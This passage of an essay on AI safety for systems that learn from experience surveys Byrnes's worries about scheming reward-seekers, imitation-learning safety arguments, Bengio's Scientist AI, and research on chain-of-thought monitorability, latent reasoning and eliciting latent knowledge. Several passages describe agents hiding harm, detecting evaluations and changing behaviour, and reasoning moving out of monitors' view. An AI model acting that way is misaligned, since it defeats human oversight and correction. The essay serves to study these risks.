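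Byrnes makes a strong case that the 2025 proposal doesn't solve the problem. He quotes Silver saying on a DeepMind podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes's near-certainty about pretending is harder to justify, since nobody has built such an agent and tested it. A commenter on his post suggests that training may produce a collection of habits and aversions instead of a schemer that thinks about reward. Byrnes replies that an agent could be just as callous if callousness seemed right to it. That is true, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce callous habits.

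A language model could also serve as the reward network, judging whether the user would approve of what the agent did. It would reject the paint shaker. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses that reward functions are written in code, not natural language, but a learned judge would partly avoid this limitation. He had earlier replied to such ideas that they change the form of specification gaming without removing it. The agent would be rewarded for whatever fools the judge, and the judge has only the evidence that reaches it. A language model would also bring back the human perspective that the agent was supposed to do without.

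Byrnes considers the more drastic remedy of rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. That would give the agent less reason to seize control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He says nobody knows a solution yet, but he thinks one probably exists and hopes to find it by working out how the human brain makes kindness rewarding.

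### What Silver and Sutton expect to help

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in. But they think learning from experience could make systems safer in three ways.

The first is that an agent could notice when it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. This is an advantage over a frozen system that keeps giving the same bad advice, but it depends on what the agent does with the information. An agent could also use signs of suspicion to deceive people more effectively, as a con artist does.

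The second is that people could correct a bad reward function gradually. Silver and Sutton use Nick Bostrom's example of a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, and say that signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set one another, and add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Gradual correction works when harm is visible, slow and reversible, as with the exhausted user. But Byrnes's argument is about an agent with a reason to hide the harm until nobody can reverse it.

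The third is that physical experiments take time. A new drug needs trials that no amount of intelligence can complete overnight, and such delays could slow AI systems that are improving themselves. But this limit applies only where progress depends on the physical world, so it wouldn't slow a system that was writing software, proving theorems or persuading people. Training in fast simulations, as Silver now plans, would weaken the limit further.

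### Watching agents in a simulation

As part of his more recent answer on safety, Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that those simulations would also let researchers see how an agent behaves towards others, including "lesser intelligences". One of his investors, Ravi Mhatre, said the approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Byrnes would say the opposite, since he thinks language models get their decency from human text. Both could be partly right, because human text also contains plenty of cruelty.

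Researchers could put one strong agent on a simulated island with several weak ones and not enough food, then run the scenario thousands of times, changing whether the weak agents are useful to the strong one and whether anyone can punish it. This could show, before they release the strong agent, whether it shares food only with those who can help or punish it. They could also compare different rewards and drop the ones that produce cruelty.

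Good behaviour would be weaker evidence. If the strong agent harmed nobody in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an agent that made a million similar decisions a day would do harm about 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the real decisions resemble the simulated ones. The island might not give the agent a chance to do anything like persuading an engineer to grant it more access, and an agent that had learned to respect the simulated creatures' distress might not respond to human distress.

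The agent might also realise it was being tested. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that current AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. An agent that had spent its whole life in simulations might have no concept of a test, at least until someone connected it to the real world. It would then face new opportunities, and the earlier test results would be least informative.

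Researchers could make such tests more useful by training an adversary, like those used to attack KataGo, to search for situations in which the strong agent turns against the weak ones. This would find more failures than watching the agent, but KataGo's developers discovered how hard it is to find them all.

### Staying close to people

The opposite approach is to keep a system's behaviour as human as possible. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be imitating people extremely poorly, which training pushes it away from doing.

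Cohen and Hutter defend this against six arguments that something dangerous could develop inside an imitator. One is that the imitator could contain a hidden planner that copies people during training so that it can pursue its own goal after release. They reply that during training, such a planner's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Since a fixed "yes" would do that job just as well, training should gradually remove the planner or repurpose its connections. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

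Another argument is that an imitator that can simulate a person making plans must contain a planner, which might then decide to take over. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A novelist can invent a character's plan to conquer the world without carrying it out, and the plan wouldn't work anyway, because the novelist doesn't know one that would.

No human has gained total control, but none has ever had an easy chance to, so we can learn little from the records about what people would do if they could. This weakens the main argument, though less so for an imitator with ordinary human abilities, which wouldn't have the chance either.

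It also applies only to pure imitators, which today's leading language models are not. Developers train them further with reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitated people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty may not keep a very capable agent under control. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't predict for certain what a person would do, so it gives some probability even to strange actions. Suppose it gives one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9, and will still take it if the extra reward is large enough. The agent can also look for unfamiliar situations, where the imitator rules out very little. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain,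 but according to a discussion of the paper, nobody can yet compute such an imitator without approximations.

Pure imitation limits a system's ability. AlphaStar, for example, became much stronger once it went beyond imitation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) acknowledges that an imitator would mostly act as its human mentor would. It proposes a cautious agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often, in the hope that it will outperform some mentors, although the general argument for this is informal. Voting and breadth of knowledge can make an imitator better than any one person, but they don't supply discoveries that nobody has made.

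Speed could make up for some of this. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as technology improves. At 100 times human speed, a copy of a good mathematician would do a year's work in under four days, and a developer could run thousands of copies. A large enough team might count as a superintelligence, even if no copy was cleverer than the original. But the speed would also weaken the safety argument. No person has ever thought 100 times faster than everyone else, so the team would have no human behaviour to imitate in that position.

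### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to keep human records without imitating the people who wrote them. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true without trying to achieve anything. His research organisation, LawZero, has since worked out the idea in more detail. Bengio and colleagues describe how it would learn:

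1. Software rewrites each source as a statement about who said what. For example, a dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as plain facts.
2. A part called the Explainer suggests hidden facts that could account for each record. If someone made a claim, one of these must be that the claim is true.
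3. The Predictor learns to give every statement the probability that all the evidence supports, and training penalises it when its probabilities don't fit together.
4. Training uses a fixed set of records. Nobody rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, or chooses between versions of it on that basis.

Silver's flat-earth society shows how this differs from pretraining. The Predictor would ideally follow Bayes' rule, which updates the odds between two hypotheses:

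```
new odds of round to flat  =  old odds  ×  P(records | round) / P(records | flat)
```

Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a round Earth. The society's library has 1,000 sermons about the edge of the world, but priests copy one another and would have written the same sermons whatever the Earth's shape, so the sermons don't change the odds. The library also has ten measurements of the Sun's height at different ports, each three times as likely if the Earth is round as if it is flat. Together, the measurements multiply the odds of a round Earth by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which brings them to about 59 to 1 in favour. A language model trained on the same library might just repeat the sermons.

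This answers Silver's thought experiment when the records contain the evidence, but it relies on the Predictor accounting for why people say things. If it treated each sermon as independent evidence that was just 1% less likely on a round Earth, the odds would shift to about 390 to 1 in favour of a flat one. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain many records more simply than separate accounts of what each author said, but they accept that this has to be tested. The result of any new experiment would go into the data for a later round of training.

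The safety argument is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. To help a dangerous plan along, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk again and again, in ways that fitted together. Few possible predictors would do this by chance, and the training gives no reward for it. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that:

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C × R
```

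R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so for now the formula is mainly a guide to what researchers would have to show.

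As a second safeguard, a program would have the Predictor estimate how much each of its own answers would raise the odds of a particular harm, compared with giving no answer. The program would withhold any answer that raised the odds too much. For example, an answer that raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would multiply the odds by about ten.

Critics can object that accurate answers in training don't guarantee honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as one that reports what the system considers most probable. Rewarding true answers can produce a system that is honest during training but not afterwards. For example, it might learn to say whatever its developers would mark as correct, which matches the truth only on questions they can check. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to state its hidden assumptions in words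 and assign them consistent probabilities, which makes it hard to lie consistently. They concede that the network could still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

Predictions can also change the world. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a prediction that the bank is safe might be just as accurate. Choosing between the two predictions means deciding what should happen. Bengio and colleagues would leave that decision to a separate program with explicit rules that people can inspect.

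The practical objections may be harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the sources has to achieve but give no finished method for doing it. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for problems of this size. They also don't plan to start from an existing language model, so developers would have to give up the most successful starting point they have. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained this way could match today's models, let alone exceed them.

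Many customers will also want an AI system that acts. They could build an agent around the Predictor, but the paper's guarantees don't cover that agent or people who use honest predictions to do harm. The Predictor couldn't supply the agent's values. "Torture is wrong" would enter its data as something people have said, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor would arrive at moral truth. People would still have to decide which harms to guard against and how much risk to accept.

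## Could people still understand and correct it?

Bengio and colleagues propose a Predictor that would express its hidden assumptions in words, but a system that learned entirely from its own experience might have no words for its assumptions. Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems "harder to interpret", and they suggest no remedy. A system that learned only from experience would also be harder to correct, because its owners could retrain it after it did something bad but could stop a bad plan in advance only if they recognised it.

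### Why people can partly read current models

A language model normally does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, which is too little for a hard problem, so it writes down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reads them back. Someone multiplying 347 by 286 on paper does the same when she writes 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 before adding them up. Anyone who reads the paper can see how she got 99,242, or where she made a mistake. Linch (2026) calls the readability of a model's chain of thought an accidental safety benefit in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, because people can check it, and so can a weaker AI model that they trust more.

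The notes are in human language because the model was pretrained on a huge number of worked solutions. Its first attempts look like those solutions, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the attempts that succeed. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking the notes for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor models this way may be easily lost.

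One reason is that the notes are not a full record of the model's thinking. A reader learns most from them when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without them. The model can solve easier problems without writing out its reasoning, much as a mathematician can work out 7 × 8 without writing anything down.

### Reasoning without words

Rewarding a model for correct answers does nothing to keep its reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's scores. A bilingual reader could have followed the mixed version, so it was hardly an alien way of thinking. But if keeping reasoning readable lowers performance even slightly, competing developers have a reason to stop doing it.

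Other researchers have removed the words on purpose, as Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did with a system called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Normally the model uses this list to pick a token, then starts the next step from that token. Coconut skips the token and feeds the list straight back into the model.

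The list can hold much more information than a word. GPT-2, the small model Hao and colleagues used, has 50,257 possible tokens, so choosing one conveys at most about 16 bits. The list in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold about 12,000 bits, though a network would use far less. Hao and colleagues found signs that Coconut used this extra capacity to keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written sentence commits to one.

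| How the model reasoned | School arithmetic | Logic puzzles that need planning |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Internal numbers (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Wordless reasoning did much better than written reasoning on the puzzles but worse on arithmetic. It also depended on words during training. Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and replaced the steps with internal numbers a few at a time. When they left out this gradual replacement, the arithmetic score fell to 14.4%, lower than with no intermediate steps.

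Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) later trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes each token. The model learned to do this without worked examples. According to draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a similar looped design. Looped models still write words, but they do more of their computation between them.

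### Readable reasoning in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported fairly reassuring evidence that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. By November, the company expected this written reasoning to become a weaker guide to their thinking as models grew more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write, and that better pretraining and some design changes let them solve more problems without writing anything down. Models' control over their written reasoning and their ability to solve problems without it are both imperfect measures of how well people can monitor them.

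Other groups report the same trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. In its tests of new models, the UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that monitoring relies on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

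The finding about pretraining complicates Silver and Sutton's concession. Researchers measure pretraining by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty in the pretraining formula. A penalty of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing evenly among ten tokens. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. Yudkowsky's "8051 =" example suggests a reason, since the model has to find the factors before it writes the next token. Learning to predict human text therefore trains a model to reason without writing the steps down, and keeping the model close to human data would not by itself keep its reasoning readable.

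Developers can push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

```
information  =  uncertainty about the output  −  uncertainty left after reading the reasoning
```

Suppose a model answers yes or no equally often, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about its answer. If the model's reasoning lets the reader predict the answer 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The method improved three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and it also helped models that had not been degraded. But the formula rewards a private code as much as plain English. A model that already writes English can easily be informative in English, but the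 formula would give a model trained from scratch no incentive to use it.

### Protecting a diamond in a world of fields

Even a system with perfectly open reasoning might not share the concepts in its instructions. A system's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world, such as cups, doors and people. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that designers may define an agent's goal in terms of its ontology. If the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, in which case the agent can't plan towards it until that meaning is settled.

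Suppose a jeweller tells a system to protect a one-carat diamond. In the system's first world model, "the diamond is in the vault" scores 1 and "the diamond is gone" scores 0. The system then learns a more accurate model that contains no objects, only fields, which are quantities with a value at every point in space. Where the old model had a diamond, the new one has a pattern that people would describe as about 10²² carbon atoms, all shaking with heat, with no marked boundary between the diamond and the air.

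De Blanc explored translating between the two models by matching states that behave alike. The old values then carry over:

```
value of new state s  =  Σ  P(old state o | s) × value of o
```

A field state that almost certainly matches "the diamond is in the vault" gets a value near 1. If a machine grinds the diamond to dust inside the vault, the old model has no state for the result. The dust looks more like "the diamond is in the vault" than like the old model's second state, because the carbon is still there, so the translation might give the first state a probability of 0.8. The dust is then worth 0.8, and the system would choose grinding up the diamond over a 30% risk of theft.

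The jeweller could instead try to define the diamond directly in terms of fields:

| Rule | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Keep 0.2 grams of carbon in a diamond lattice inside the vault | Allows dust, or a swap for a different stone |
| Keep the fields in the vault as close as possible to their present values | Favours freezing the vault and never opening it |
| Keep the same carbon together in one piece inside the vault | Stops the jeweller from taking the diamond out to sell it |
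| Keep the camera's picture of the diamond unchanged | Allows a photograph in front of the camera |

All four rules rate an untouched diamond above an empty vault, so showing the system those two cases would not reveal which rule it had learned.

Physicists believe that a diamond is a pattern in fields, but they still use the concept of a diamond because it helps predict things like what will scratch glass and what a thief will want. If capable learners tend to converge on such useful concepts, a system trained from scratch would also have something close to "diamond", and people would still need to find it in the system.

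Wentworth describes this problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he argues that people care about things in their own models of the world, not about what they observe or the state of every particle. The jeweller wants the diamond to be safe even when nobody is looking. An instruction therefore has to point from a concept in a person's head to its counterpart in the machine, and sometimes no counterpart exists. A householder in 1800 might have asked for a home free of miasma, the bad air that doctors blamed for disease. A system that understood germs would find no miasma. It could do nothing, perfume the rooms or disinfect the well. The householder would probably have preferred the clean well, but the system couldn't tell that from the instruction alone.

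### Getting a system to report what it knows

If the machine does have the concept, people still need a way to get it to report what it knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) took up this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, one network predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the first one's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

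Training could produce either of two reporters. One translates the predictor's world model into answers, while the other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. If people are right about all 10,000 training cases, both reporters answer them all correctly. They disagree only when the cameras are misleading, which is when the jeweller needs the truth. Training might even favour the second reporter, because modelling a person could be simpler than translating a world model very unlike a person's.

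Christiano and his colleagues considered many training methods and found a possible failure in each. A prize contest in 2022 drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. Christiano's group rejected any method that could conceivably fail, so we can't infer from their work how often real training would produce the bad reporter.

### Translating internal activity into text

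Anthropic's researchers have trained a kind of reporter without telling it any right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two extra networks, both of which start as copies of the model they want to understand:

1. The researchers run text through the model and record its activations at one token.
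2. The first copy turns these numbers into a few paragraphs of English.
3. The second copy sees only the English and tries to recover the numbers.
4. Training rewards the first copy when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, and improves the second copy's guesses.

They score the result like this:

```
score  =  1  −  (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)
```

Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the English captures much, but not all, of what is in the activations.

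In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. The English description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit a mouse instead, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured a plan that the model used.

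The method has also helped researchers find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more reliable when it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors for its released models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

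His team used to aim at a complete account of how neural networks work, but has moved towards methods that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. So two of the leading groups now put less weight on explaining a whole network, even for models that write fluent English.

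The scoring formula doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be in English. The text is readable because of the model's starting point. When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the first copy produced nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also penalised the first copy for moving too far from its starting point. The J-lens, another Anthropic tool, reads concepts from a model's middle layers as words in the model's own vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version finds the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning more reliably. This kind of tool wouldn't work on AlphaZero, which has no vocabulary.

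### Coining words and teaching people

Some machine concepts may have no good English translation. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) propose giving them names. They add a new word to a language model as a single token and train only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produces the right kind of answer. Their first words controlled the length and variety of a model's answers.

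In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. To check an explanation, they put it into the request in place of the new word and saw whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they used words that seemed to people unrelated to the concept, so an explanation can steer the model without helping a person understand it. The new words also mostly stood for things people already understand, such as flattery, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a concept that people lack.

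A system could also learn to teach. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* compares such a model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student understands. The model would keep track of what its user knows and adapt its explanations. This approach relies on the model's cooperation, so according to the paper it is less suitable when a model may be deceptive and the stakes are high.

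In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model on school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them in a hurry made nearly twice as many mistakes. Rewarding solutions that a weaker model could check made the solutions easier for people to check too, but accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. School mathematics is also an easy case, because the researchers knew every answer.

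### What would still work without human language?

The four remedies depend on human language to different degrees:

| Remedy | What it takes from human language | What a system trained from scratch would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its reasoning | A habit of thinking in words | A language, and a reason to think in it |
| Translating its activations | Copies of the system that can already write | A separate language model, and human descriptions of what the system experiences |
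| Coining new words | A vocabulary that the new word can join | Some other way to ask for the concept |
| Teaching | The ability to hold a conversation | Demonstrations that people can study |

Teaching would probably be affected least. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved without any explanation. But they already knew chess extremely well, and AlphaZero wasn't choosing examples to suit them or to hide anything.

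Translating a system's activations into words could work where people have already described the situations it encounters. For example, researchers could pair AlphaZero's activations with a century of annotated chess games and train a language model to translate the activations into commentary. They would have much less training data for a system that learned in simulated worlds nobody had written about. People could describe what they saw in those worlds, but they would leave out anything they had no concept for, and those omissions are what they most need the translator to reveal.

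The translation would also go out of date. Sutton wants agents that keep forming new concepts for as long as they run, so a translator that researchers trained in January might give wrong translations for the same system in June. De Blanc's problem could then recur whenever the system improved its view of the world, and someone would have to check again that "diamond" still referred to the diamond.

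A system trained from scratch could learn human language later, by living among people. Its owners could then ask it about its plans. But it would have learned to speak the same way it learned everything else, by finding out what brings reward. If people rewarded answers that seemed right to them, they would again have to work out which of Christiano's two reporters they were talking to.
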